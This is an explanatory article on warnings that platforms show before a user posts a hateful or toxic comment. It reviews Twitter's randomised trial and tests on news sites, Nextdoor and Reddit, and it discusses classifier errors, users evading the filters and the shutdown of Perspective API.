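# Warnings shown before a hateful comment is posted: effects on users, classifier errors and free expression

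## What is a pre-posting warning, and who uses one?

A pre-posting warning is a message on a website or app that asks a user who has tried to submit a comment to reconsider it before it appears. Software triggers the message when it rates the wording as likely to be hateful, offensive or rude. Instagram, Nextdoor, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok all introduced such warnings between 2019 and 2021. Until then, platforms had dealt with abuse mainly by removing it after publication, which is still the more common method.

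A warning lets the author decide whether to post, which appeals to people who worry about censorship. But it also interrupts people before they post, based on an automated classification that is sometimes wrong. Researchers therefore want to know whether warned users write fewer abusive comments and how much legitimate speech they give up.

Much of the research concerns toxic comments, a wider category than hate speech. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation, though definitions differ by platform and by law. A toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. Calling a stranger an idiot over a parking space is toxic but is not hate speech. A writer can also argue politely that an ethnic minority deserves fewer rights, and software designed to detect rudeness may miss it.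 Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Google's widely used toxicity classifier systematically misses hate speech that readers recognise only with background knowledge.

Platforms mostly aim their warnings at rude comments in general, not only hateful ones. Twitter (2021) gave insults, strong language and hateful remarks as examples of what would trigger its warning. Tara Wadhwa, then TikTok's US policy director, said its warning covers any comment that "may be inappropriate or unkind". Users who see these warnings have usually written something the software rates as rude, and only sometimes something hateful.

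### From the submit button to the result

Twitter's version is the best documented, because *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes how it worked. When a user wrote an insulting reply to a tweet and clicked "Reply", a classifier checked the text before it was posted. A classifier is software that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, in this case harmful content such as threats, sexual harassment or attacks on individuals. Twitter built its classifier on BERT, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on tweets that people had labelled.

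The system then compared the score with a threshold. If the score was below the threshold, the reply appeared immediately and the user saw no sign of the check. If it was at or above the threshold, a box opened with the proposed text and the question "Want to review this before Tweeting?" (NY1, 2021). Nobody else could see the reply while the box was open. The user could send the reply unchanged, edit it, or delete it and return to the previous screen.

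Twitter restricted the warning further in Katsaros and colleagues' experiment. Only English replies to another user could trigger it, so a hateful tweet that was not a reply went out without a warning, however high the classifier would have scored it. Nobody saw the warning more than twice a day.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, publishes design patterns for platforms. Its *Hateful Comment Interstitial* (an interstitial is a screen that interrupts what the user is doing) lets a platform use a simple list of flagged words or hashtags to trigger the warning. A word list is easy to build, but it can't distinguish a slur aimed at someone from the same slur in a sentence condemning it.

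### How to count the mistakes

Any classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and an invented example can define the terms for them. In this example, 10 of 100 comments are hateful, the other 90 are legitimate, and the classifier flags 12.

| | Flagged (warning shown) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The four legitimate comments in the "flagged" column are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all hateful comments that the classifier flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate comments that it flags, 4 out of 90, or about 4%. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. A platform with these results could truthfully announce that it flags only about 4% of legitimate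 comments, even though a third of its warnings are wrong.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator raises it, the classifier might flag only seven comments, six hateful and one legitimate. Precision then rises to 86%, but recall drops to 60% because four hateful comments now get no warning. The results also depend on the base rate, which is the share of comments that are hateful. It is 10% in the example and usually much lower in practice.

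These definitions matter when reading published accuracy figures. Before its trial, Twitter had people label a sample of replies that met its criteria for a warning, and they labelled 95% of them toxic. That figure measures precision for toxicity rather than hate speech, and it doesn't show how many toxic replies the system missed.

### How much force a warning uses

Platforms can influence a comment before it appears in ways that range from mild to harsh. The mildest is a general reminder of the rules, shown to every visitor whatever they write. Katsaros and colleagues cite an experiment on Reddit's science forum in which posting the rules made new members more likely to follow them. The next mildest is a warning like Twitter's, which responds to a particular comment and which the user can dismiss.

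A forced delay goes further by making the user wait before the comment is posted. A stricter option is to hold the comment until a person approves it. YouTube holds some comments that its software flags as potentially inappropriate until the channel's owner reviews them, NDTV reported. TikTok creators can turn on a "Filter All" setting that hides every comment until they approve it, according to MARKETECH APAC (2021). The strictest option is a hard block, which refuses the comment outright.

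Warnings vary in force depending on what they threaten. According to CBS News, Instagram at one stage told users that a flagged comment "may go against our guidelines", that it would probably be hidden, and that the company might investigate whether to delete their account. Instagram had kept its sternest wording for people who repeatedly tried to post such comments, but its parent company, Meta, announced in *Protecting Our Community from Abuse on Instagram* (2021) that users would see the stronger message on the first attempt. Users can still post after such a warning, but it is harder to call it a nudge. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing incentives much, whereas a threat to someone's account does change their incentives.

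Most of these systems interrupt hateful comments rather than stop them, though news reports and company announcements often say "stopping". ADL's *Hateful Post Interstitial* recommends letting the user either go back and edit or continue and take responsibility for the consequences. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, notes that TikTok leaves the final decision to the user. In Twitter's trial, users posted 69% of the flagged replies after the warning. The platform adds friction, an extra step that slows posting, and ADL concedes that this breaks the train of thought of everyone who encounters it.

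### Why interrupt people at all?

The usual argument for these warnings is that people post some offensive comments in anger and regret them later. Katsaros and colleagues took it from an earlier study of regret among Facebook users, in which negative or offensive comments were a common theme. People explained that they had been venting frustration or had written in a "hot", or highly emotional, state. A pause of a few seconds might lead someone who would later regret a comment to reconsider before posting it. Twitter made this argument to its users in May 2020, writing, "When things get heated, you may say things you don't mean."

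The psychologist Martin Graff, writing on the law blog Inforrm, connected this to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which is effortless and barely controlled, and slow thinking, which is deliberate. A prompt may trigger slow thinking. Meta gave a different reason in *Updates to How We Protect People on Instagram From Abuse* (2022), where it described people who "mean well but may misjudge" the effect of their words on others. These people need information more than time, and the warning tells them that the comment could hurt someone.

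Neither reason applies to people who mean what they write. Graff points out that trolls are indifferent to the pain they cause or enjoy it, and that others will still post abuse after careful thought. Katsaros and colleagues list retribution and moral outrage among the motives for offensive posts, and they cite experiments in which people saw harassment as more deserved when its target had done something wrong. An author who feels justified may see the warning as an obstacle to self-defence. Someone with a settled contempt for an ethnic group feels it even when calm, so a pause doesn't change their mind. The warning can even help such a person evade detection, since ADL expects some users to respell words until the software no longer catches them.

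The argument from regret therefore applies much better to insults written in a quarrel than to committed hate speech. But the people who write the two are not clearly separate groups. In Twitter's trial, frequent offenders revised or dropped their first flagged reply about as often as occasional ones did.

### Adoption, and who still shows a warning

In the early 2010s, before platforms introduced their own warnings, an American teenager named Trisha Prabhu devised ReThink. The app looks for hurtful messages as adolescents type them and asks whether they really want to send them.

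Instagram was the first large platform to adopt pre-posting warnings, and Neowin dates its warnings on comments to the summer of 2019. That December, Instagram extended them to captions in some countries, telling users when a caption resembled others that had been reported for bullying (Meta, *Our Progress on Leading the Fight Against Online Bullying*, 2019). The neighbourhood network Nextdoor launched its Kindness Reminder in September 2019. The software drew on comments that neighbours had flagged, and users could consult the guidelines, edit their reply or decide not to post it (Nextdoor, *Announcing Our New Feature to Promote Kindness in Neighborhoods*, 2019).

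Twitter began a limited test of its warning on iPhones in May 2020. The early version often failed to tell offensive language from sarcasm or friendly banter, so some people saw the warning unnecessarily. Twitter reworked the system and released it a year later on iPhones and Android phones for accounts set to English. YouTube introduced its warning in December 2020, at first in its Android app (Android Police, 2020). YouTube presented it as part of an effort to make its products work better for everyone, and for the Black community in particular. TikTok followed in March 2021. Katsaros and colleagues also list Pinterest and Wikipedia as adopters, and ADL lists OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for news publishers.

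In October 2022, Instagram added a variation that notifies people when they are about to reply to a comment that the software rates as offensive, so the notification depends on what someone else wrote. It launched in six languages.

YouTube and Instagram still described their warnings in 2026. YouTube's help page *Post & interact with comments* says that users may get a reminder before posting if the system finds that their comment could offend others, and that the feature exists only for English and Spanish. Meta's guide for parents, *Creating safe, age-appropriate experiences on Instagram*, describes warnings that tell the author the platform may remove or hide the comment.

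It is less clear whether other platforms still show these warnings. X (2025), formerly Twitter, listed its controls on illegal hate speech in a risk assessment required by European Union law, and did not include a reply prompt. This is weak evidence that X has dropped the prompt, because the assessment refers readers to earlier reports for product-level safety features. In 2025, TikTok told Singapore's media regulator about several tools against unwanted comments. These were filters and controls for the person receiving the comments, so the absence of a prompt for people writing them is little evidence that TikTok has stopped using one. Nextdoor (2023) still listed the Kindness Reminder among its features in November 2023. It is uncertain whether Pinterest still shows a warning.

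### Perspective API and its withdrawal

A publisher that wanted to warn its commenters needed a classifier, and for most of the past decade the easiest one to obtain was Perspective API. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, developed it from a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and launched it in 2017. Perspective was free, covered 18 languages and returned a result in about a tenth of a second, fast enough to run while a user waits. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb were among those that built it into their comment systems. Twitter used its own classifier but borrowed Perspective's definition of toxicity when it asked people to check the results.

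The publisher sends Perspective a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Identity attack is the closest of these to hate speech, and some researchers use it as a substitute. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section, so a toxicity score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of similar comments in a real discussion are toxic. There is therefore no natural threshold, and a value that suits one site may work badly on another.

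Perspective scored a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addressed or what it replied to, so a joke between friends got the same score as the same words directed at a stranger. It scored only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw also retrained the model without labelling the versions, so a comment could trigger a warning one month but not the next, even if the publisher hadn't changed its settings.

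Jigsaw is closing the service, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of operation. The company stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe platforms turning instead to large language models, which apply a moderation policy written in ordinary language. These models' policies differ on what counts as hate. The policy for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma names racial slurs, while WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define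 it. A publisher that replaces Perspective with one of these models will change which comments set off its warning, even if the warning's wording stays the same.

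## What happened when Twitter tested the warning in a randomised trial?

Twitter tested its reply warning in a randomised trial of 219,052 users in early 2021. The group that could see the warning sent about 6% fewer offensive replies than the group that could not. Katsaros and colleagues published the results in 2022 and knew of no other platform that had released detailed findings about its own warning. They measured offensive replies in general and gave no separate result for hate speech.

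### How the trial worked

The trial ran for six weeks, from February 26 to April 8, 2021. Twitter randomly assigned users to one of two groups when they first wrote an eligible reply, meaning an English reply to another user that the classifier scored at or above the threshold. The 109,501 people in the warned group saw the message when they tried to send an eligible reply, up to twice a day. The 109,551 people in the control group never saw it, and their eligible replies appeared on the site immediately.

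Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Without a control group, Twitter couldn't have told how much of any change was due to the warning, because someone who has just been rude in an argument may be politer the next day anyway.

The trial included only users who wrote at least one eligible reply during the six weeks. They replied often, averaging 199 replies each in the control group, but most were not habitual offenders. Across both groups, 63% wrote only one eligible reply and 8% wrote five or more.

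### Offensive replies, deletions and responses

The table gives the four main outcomes. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the warning had no effect.

| Outcome | Control | Warned | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent per user | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% | below 0.001 |
| All replies sent per user | 198.79 | 201.47 | +1.3% | 0.28 |
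| Tweets deleted after posting, per user | 17.96 | 18.02 | +0.3% | 0.88 |
| Offensive share of responses to eligible replies | 3.1% | 2.9% | −5.8% | 0.02 |

Warned users sent an average of 0.40 fewer offensive replies each over the trial, or about 44,000 fewer across the whole warned group. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 4% and 9%. The total number of replies did not change significantly, but that doesn't rule out some people giving up legitimate comments.

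Many offensive replies were sent without a warning. Users sent about six each but wrote only about two that were eligible for one. Katsaros and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the limit of two warnings a day probably accounts for part of it, because someone in a long quarrel can send far more than two insults.

The trial provides little evidence for or against the argument from regret. Katsaros and colleagues expected warned users to delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they would post fewer things in haste, but found no difference. Deletions varied so much from user to user that the groups could easily have differed by 0.8 deletions per person through chance alone, while the warning prevented only 0.4 offensive replies per person. Even if users would have regretted and deleted every one of those replies, the trial would probably have missed the effect. Twitter also had a survey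 in which most people admitted having tweeted something they later regretted, but it doesn't show that these were the kind of replies Twitter's software flagged.

The last row of the table shows that people outside the trial were slightly less likely to respond offensively to a warned user's eligible reply. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that people imitate the tone around them, so a milder reply draws milder answers. This comparison is less reliable than the others because warned users had already cancelled some of their eligible replies, and nobody could respond to those. If they tended to cancel the ones most likely to start a fight, the share of offensive responses would fall even if softer wording had no effect.

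### What became of 100 warnings

For every 100 warnings, users sent 69 replies unchanged, cancelled 9 and edited 22 before posting. The editing was often superficial.

| What the user did | Per 100 warnings |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Edited it to be milder | 8 |
| Edited it, but left it equally offensive | 13 |
| Edited it to be more offensive | 1 |

About 17 in 100 warnings therefore led to a milder reply or no reply, and the other 83 were followed by replies at least as offensive as the original drafts.

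The counts of replies sent, cancelled and edited come from Twitter's records of every warning, but the breakdown of the edits comes from a much smaller sample. One author developed a set of labels by comparing the original and posted versions of about 40 edited replies, then discarded those replies and labelled 100 others from the trial's first week. The other two authors labelled the same 100 without seeing that author's choices.

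By majority vote, 37 of the 100 edits removed profanity or other attacking language. In 18, the user only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, a missing letter or an emoji, and in 9 the user abbreviated one. So 27% of the edits changed how a swear word looked and nothing else. Another 23 made no substantive change to the offensive part, 9 replaced one attack with another that was just as bad, and 3 added an attack. (The published labels add up to 99.)

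All three authors chose the same label for 69 of the edits, and at least two agreed on every one. That is fairly good agreement for a judgement of this kind, but the count of milder edits depended on who did the labelling. One author counted 36, another 37 and the third 28. Sampling error adds about ten percentage points in either direction, so the true number of milder edits per 100 warnings, estimated at 8, could be anywhere from 6 to 10.

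Some edits made a reply milder but still left it insulting. In an invented example that Katsaros and colleagues use to illustrate the label, the writer drops a sexual taunt but still calls the other person a moron. Twitter asked outside annotators to judge 1,113 edited replies, and a majority rated 34% of them not toxic, which comes to about 7 per 100 warnings. The annotators saw only the posted version, so some of these replies may have been harmless before the edit. In a sample Twitter checked before the trial, annotators rated 5% of eligible replies not toxic.

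The labels also measure offensiveness on a single scale, so they are a poor guide to hate speech. In another invented example, a user rewrites an obscene insult to Jesus as a sentence that uses "gay" as a term of abuse, and the label is "equally offensive". By most definitions of hate speech, the second version is arguably worse, because it turns a group's identity into an insult. A trial that counted only hateful replies might have recorded that edit as a failure.

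### Repeated warnings

Users paid most attention to the first warning they saw. They cancelled 11% of the replies that triggered it. With each further warning, they cancelled a smaller share and sent a larger share unchanged.

The warnings' effect could appear to decline even if no individual changed, because only people who keep writing offensive replies see a fifth warning, and they may be harder to persuade. To check this, Katsaros and colleagues grouped users by how many eligible replies they wrote during the trial. Within each group, the share of replies sent unchanged still rose from one warning to the next. Frequent offenders responded to their first warning much like everyone else, then became less responsive.

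Security researchers have seen the same pattern. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about privacy permissions. Participants heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the drop was smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Those warnings concerned a risk to the users themselves, so they are only loosely comparable to warnings about insults. Katsaros and colleagues also recommend varying the wording and design, but their trial used a single version, so it couldn't test the idea.

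Warned users went on to write fewer eligible replies, although each warning had less effect than the one before. The next table shows how many people wrote at least a given number of these replies.

| Eligible replies written | Control users | Warned users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 109,446 | 109,394 | 0.0% |
| At least 2 | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
| At least 3 | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
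| At least 4 | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
| At least 5 | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

The gap grows because small reductions accumulate, not because the warning works better with repetition. Warned users who had written one eligible reply were 4.3% less likely than control users to write a second. Among those who had written four, warned users were only 1.6% less likely to write a fifth.

In May 2021, before the paper appeared, Twitter said that people composed about 11% fewer offensive replies after their first warning, according to MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021). Twitter attributed this to a year of tests, but the trial's totals produce the same number. After their first eligible reply, control users composed 116,649 more and warned users composed 103,454, which is 11% fewer. This is the most direct measure of a later effect, because nobody had seen a warning when they wrote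 their first eligible reply.

A larger figure that is also in circulation appears to be wrong. The paper's discussion section reports that 20% fewer warned users wrote five or more eligible replies, but its results section and table give 12.9%. Both figures must refer to the same measure, because the table's last row contains 17,682 users, the same 8% of participants that the paper elsewhere describes as having written five or more. The mismatch is in both the December 2021 preprint by Katsaros and colleagues and the version published in May 2022.

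The newsletter Garbage Day and Gizmodo's *More Twitter Users Act Nicer if the Platform Just Asks Them To* both quoted the 20%. The trial doesn't show how many people changed their behaviour, but Gizmodo took the 6% reduction in replies to mean that 6% of users had improved, and calculated that more than seven million people might be posting less negative content.

Katsaros and colleagues think that warned users became more careful before posting. This could explain both trends, since the replies that still triggered a warning would be the ones users were determined to send. Cancelling a first insult may also have ended some quarrels, leaving fewer occasions for a second. A less welcome explanation is that users learned which spellings the software missed.

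### Measuring success with the classifier that triggers the warning

Twitter used the same classifier and threshold to decide who saw a warning and to count the offensive replies people sent. Suppose someone writes an insult, sees the warning and replaces a vowel with an asterisk. The recipient still reads the same insult, but if the new spelling scores below the threshold, Twitter counts one fewer offensive reply.

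Control users had no reason to evade the classifier, because they never learned that it had flagged anything. The classifier might therefore miss more offensive replies in the warned group than in the control group, and the difference would look like better behaviour. Such evasion is common elsewhere. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that most of the profanity still visible in the game platform's chat used altered spellings, abbreviations or substitutes.

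TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, describe how even a highly accurate classifier's mistakes can distort a study's results in any direction if they are related to what is being studied. This can happen when the software that measures behaviour also shapes it. The researchers ran 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity through Perspective, which was right 92% of the time. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when they used Perspective's labels, but the relationship disappeared when they used the human labels.

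Twitter's published totals limit how much of the 6.4% reduction could be illusory in this way. The total reduction was 0.40 replies per person. Edits that only disguised or abbreviated a swear word came to about 0.12 per person, so they would explain less than a third of the reduction even if every disguised word escaped the classifier. Cancellations would explain more. Warned users wrote an average of 1.94 eligible replies each, and cancelling 9% of them would remove about 0.17 per person, although some users may have retyped a cancelled reply in other words.

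The calculation covers only edits made in response to a warning. Someone who starts disguising offensive words with asterisks after one warning never triggers a second, and so is counted as reformed. The 11% drop in later eligible replies is therefore less certain than the cancellations, which Twitter could observe directly.

Twitter could have settled the matter by having people rate a random sample of all replies from both groups, without knowing which group each reply came from. Its annotators instead rated eligible replies before the trial and edited replies during it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using a human-labelled sample to correct the statistical estimate, but found that only one of 48 published studies using such classifiers had made any correction.

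In a later experiment on Reddit, the size of the effect depended on the measure. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) tested a feature that lets volunteer moderators set rules that are applied while a user drafts a post. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 users across 33 communities to see the guidance or not. Reddit's automatic filter, AutoModerator, removed 35% fewer posts from those who saw it. Other users reported their posts 9% less often, and removals by human moderators did not change significantly. Some posts that the filter would once have caught may have reached the moderators instead. A study that counted only the filter's removals would have made the guidance look much more effective. The experiment doesn't replicate Twitter's, because the guidance concerned each community's own rules rather than offensive language in particular.

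### What kind of speech, and which users

Twitter aimed the warning at language that was unpleasant but allowed, which its own account of the trial called "just plain ugly speech". Serious hate speech broke the platform's rules and was already subject to removal. Some hateful replies must have triggered the warning, but Katsaros and colleagues did not count them or report how the users who wrote them responded. The effect on hateful replies could have been larger or smaller than 6.4%, or there could have been none.

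The trial covered only English, and users elsewhere seem to respond differently. Twitter reported that warned users changed or deleted their replies over 30% of the time in the United States and about 47% of the time in Brazil, where the warning was in Portuguese. Brazilian users may have been more willing to reconsider, or the Portuguese classifier may have flagged different kinds of reply. Twitter gave no comparison with unwarned users in Brazil, so the higher figure doesn't show that the warning reduced offensive replies more there.

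The participants may also have been mostly iPhone users. Social Media Today reported that Twitter released the test to selected iOS users, though the paper doesn't specify a device. Twitter had shelved an earlier version during the 2020 US election period, so the published trial provides no evidence of how people respond to a warning during a campaign.

Six weeks is short for a claim about lasting change, and many participants were in the trial for less. Someone who wrote a first eligible reply on April 1 was in it for a week. Warned users also knew throughout that another warning might appear. Katsaros and colleagues call the later reduction "a broader and sustained change in user behavior", but they didn't follow people after the warnings stopped to see whether a habit had formed.

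Other attempts to change habitual behaviour have struggled to produce lasting effects. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot talked to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and tried to help them understand what was wrong with the comments. A month later, there was no significant change in the users' toxic behaviour. The chatbot spoke to users after they had posted, whereas Twitter's warning appears before, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about whether the warning's effects last, since nobody has measured them beyond six weeks.

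### Twitter's role and the lack of a replication

Twitter funded the research, and all three authors worked there at the time, as they disclose in the paper. Many researchers don't disclose such ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in leading journals and found that about half had authors with recent ties to technology companies. Only 20% disclosed such a tie anywhere in the article. They also point out that industry can bias a field without anyone falsifying results, for instance by supporting the topics and methods most likely to produce findings that suit it.

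Twitter had an interest in a good result. Paul Lee, a senior product manager at Twitter, said that abusive behaviour was one of the main reasons people left the service, and a warning that reduces abuse without reducing the number of replies suits an advertising business. The paper does report plenty of unflattering results, including the failed prediction about deletions and the finding that most edits left the reply as offensive as before. That makes selective reporting within the paper less likely, but readers can't tell from it whether Twitter ran other tests and chose not to publish them. The paper also mentions no public registration of its hypotheses before the trial.

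As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the trial or reanalysed its data. The paper points to no public data set, and repeating the experiment would require the company's cooperation, because only a platform can randomly show a feature to some of its users. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) reports a social media experiment run independently of the large platforms, but the experiment didn't test a pre-posting warning. Two designs meant to encourage curiosity lowered the toxicity scores of participants' posts but not of their comments.

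The closest later work, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026), shares an author with the Twitter study. It cites the Twitter trial as evidence that warnings reduce offensive posting, both immediately and later, but adds no new data on warnings. Its two trials, each with 100,000 Nextdoor users, tested whether hiding offensive content from readers would lead people to write less of it. Neither detected a change in how much offensive content people created, although the second removed 95% of views of offensive posts.

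Grüning and Katsaros suggest that the results differ because Twitter warned users that something was wrong, whereas Nextdoor hid their content without telling them. This is plausible, but the Nextdoor trials are a weak test of it because they enrolled ordinary visitors, who hardly ever wrote anything offensive. In the second trial, participants averaged 0.002 offensive comments each over 60 days, so a 6% reduction like Twitter's would have been far too small to detect.

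## Do warnings work on other platforms?

Results from other platforms are in the same direction as those from Twitter's trial, but most are much less detailed. On several news sites, between a third and two-fifths of the people who saw a warning edited their comment. Nextdoor and the dating app Tinder report that their warnings cut unwanted content by 10% to 15%, though neither describes a control group. None of these results separates hate speech from other toxic, offensive or rule-breaking content.

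### OpenWeb's test on news sites

OpenWeb tested warnings from May through July 2020 on sites including AOL, Salon, Newsweek, RT and Sky Sports. The test covered about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments, according to OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020). OpenWeb's moderation software, which drew on Perspective, checked each comment when the user submitted it. If the software was about to reject the comment or send it to a human moderator, the user first saw a message suggesting another look. The user could then edit the comment, or post it anyway and accept the moderation system's decision. OpenWeb allowed only one warning per comment, to stop users from rewording a comment until it passed.

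Guy Simon, in *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, gives the results for users who saw a warning:

- 34% edited the comment.
- 36% posted it unchanged.
- 12% gave up.
- 18% tried to post it again, either by refreshing the page or by placing it in a reply to an existing comment.

Of those who edited, 54% produced a version that was not automatically rejected, which is about 18% of everyone warned. Jigsaw, which supplied Perspective and worked with OpenWeb on the test, reports that these versions met the sites' standards and were published. But according to Simon, some of them went to a human moderator, who could still reject them. This was no improvement for comments that would have gone to a moderator without the edit.

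OpenWeb staff also compared hundreds of edited comments with the originals. Some users removed an insult and kept their political point. One had called Barack Obama a liar and added an abbreviated obscenity, then deleted only the obscenity. Another, arguing that China would evade trade rules by relabelling its goods, changed "crap" to "stuff" and dropped a sentence predicting that Democrats would call the reader a racist. That edit removed a little of the argument as well as the vulgarity. Other users disguised the insult, for example by putting spaces between the letters of a swear word. One replaced a comment about Democrats with a complaint about censorship.

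About 45% of the edits removed or replaced the offensive words, and another 8% rewrote the whole comment. Jigsaw cites these figures in response to cynics who suspect that warnings only teach people to get past the software. The figures show that many users made a real change, but they leave out nearly half of the edits. A complete rewrite can also still be hostile. In an example Simon gives, a user replaced a string of sexist abuse with a message telling someone called Waters that they were headed to hell.

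### Did the news sites become more civil?

OpenWeb's test could measure more than editing because it had a control group that saw no warnings. Simon reports that the approval rate, the share of submitted comments that were approved, was 2% to 4% higher among users in the warned group. A small rise in approvals can mean a proportionally larger fall in rejections. If moderation approved 85 of every 100 comments without warnings and 88 with them, the approval rate would rise by three percentage points, but rejections would fall by a fifth, from 15 to 12. This calculation isn't possible for the real test because Simon doesn't give the starting rate.

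As in Twitter's trial, a disguised insult that the software failed to recognise could count as a success. Simon doesn't explain how OpenWeb assigned users to the two groups or give a margin of error. In its publicity, OpenWeb emphasised a larger number, a "12.5% lift in civil and thoughtful comments", without explaining how it calculated this.

OpenWeb also wanted to know whether warnings drove people away from the comment sections. By Simon's figures, users in the warned group were 3.25% more likely to return, and slightly more of them were active. This suggests that the warnings didn't reduce participation much. OpenWeb sells its commenting system to publishers, so it had a commercial interest in that finding. It began extending the feature to its whole network after the test.

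### Local newspapers

Jigsaw also describes tests on two websites owned by the newspaper company McClatchy. The sites used Coral, commenting software from Vox Media that could ask people to rephrase a comment containing toxic language or a personal attack. Coral's designers worded the message to criticise the language without accusing the commenter.

In a six-week test on one site, 36% of the people who saw the message edited their comment to make it less toxic. In a 12-week test on the other, 40% did. On both sites, about 20% abandoned the comment and about 40% submitted a toxic comment anyway. Jigsaw calls these tests experiments but mentions no control group and doesn't give the number of commenters. It also doesn't explain how the edited comments were judged to be less toxic. The results therefore show how people responded to the message but don't establish how much toxicity it removed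 from the sites.

The largest drop in toxic comments that Jigsaw reports was at the *Southeast Missourian*, a local newspaper. After the newspaper introduced warnings in 2018, the share of submitted comments that were "very likely" to be toxic fell by 96%, and the share that were potentially toxic fell by 45%. But the warnings were part of a redesign of the comment system that also introduced Perspective. The redesign may have changed who commented or what moderators let through, and Jigsaw reports no comparison with readers who didn't get warnings.

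At first, 24% of the *Southeast Missourian*'s warned commenters revised their comments to be less toxic. That share later rose to more than 34%, and those users' comments became 21% less toxic on average. At OpenWeb, 34% of users edited their comments, but that includes users who only respelled a swear word. OpenWeb's results therefore don't support Jigsaw's conclusion that about 35% of commenters across platforms "change their behavior for the better".

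A falling toxicity score is also ambiguous, because people can learn to lower it when software shows them which words matter, whether or not the recipient would notice an improvement. Wright and Shaikh (2021) built Recast, a tool that highlights the words responsible for a high score and offers neutral alternatives. In two large user evaluations, it was very effective at helping people reduce toxicity "as detected through the model".

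### Reddit's Post Guidance

The Reddit experiment in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* had a proper control group and measured much more than removals. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Reddit. Unlike a pre-posting warning, Post Guidance reacts while the user is still writing and can block the post.

Moderators write the rules using keywords or text patterns. In AskReddit, a question-and-answer community, a rule can block any title that doesn't end with a question mark. Other published examples set a minimum length, ban links in titles or welcome new visitors. If a title contains a term from a long list that includes "help", "account" and "how to", one community shows a message saying that technical support questions are prohibited. The message doesn't block the post, so a user can still share a guide on how to finish a game.

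None of the published examples concerns hate speech. The researchers point out that a rule such as "be kind" is hard to express as a text pattern and suggest that machine learning could make such rules possible.

The experiment ran for 63 days in 2023. During the first 35 days, Reddit enrolled people when they opened the drafting page in one of 33 communities on a desktop computer. It followed each person for 28 days. The 95% intervals in the table show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

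| Outcome | Effect of guidance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% | −7.8% to −3.5% |
| Posts submitted | −13.0% | −15.8% to −10.2% |
| Posts that survived moderation | +5.8% | +0.6% to +11.2% |
| Removals by AutoModerator | −34.9% | −37.0% to −32.8% |
| Removals by human moderators | +2.7% | −1.7% to +7.2% |
| Reports by other users | −9.4% | −14.4% to −4.1% |
| Comments received | +28.6% | +8.2% to +52.9% |
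| Upvotes received | +36.1% | +10.1% to +68.1% |
| Days on which the user posted or commented | −2.0% | −5.2% to +1.3% |
| Days on which the user visited | −1.4% | −2.9% to +0.1% |

People with guidance submitted fewer posts, yet more of their posts survived. The control group submitted 53,500, of which moderation removed 56.5%. The guided group, almost identical in size, submitted 46,522 and lost 47.3%. That left the guided group with 1,259 more surviving posts from 6,978 fewer attempts. (These counts imply a rise of 5.3% per user, slightly less than the 5.8% the paper reports.)

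The researchers didn't measure how much time moderators spent, but they conclude that guidance reduced moderators' workload, because moderators review both user reports and AutoModerator's removals. The increase in comments and upvotes suggests that other members liked the guided posts more. But guided and unguided posts competed for the same readers, so the researchers expect a smaller increase if everyone has the feature.

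Guidance made no clear difference to how often people later visited, voted or contributed. In the smaller group of users who managed to submit a post, guided users were active on 14% more days, but moderators removed their posts 17.7% more often. The researchers suspect that some people learned from the guidance how to evade AutoModerator, which often enforced similar rules.

This second comparison is less reliable than the main one. Guidance discouraged some people from posting, so the guided users who remained may have been unusually committed or determined to break the rules. Either could produce a difference even if guidance didn't change their behaviour. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias.

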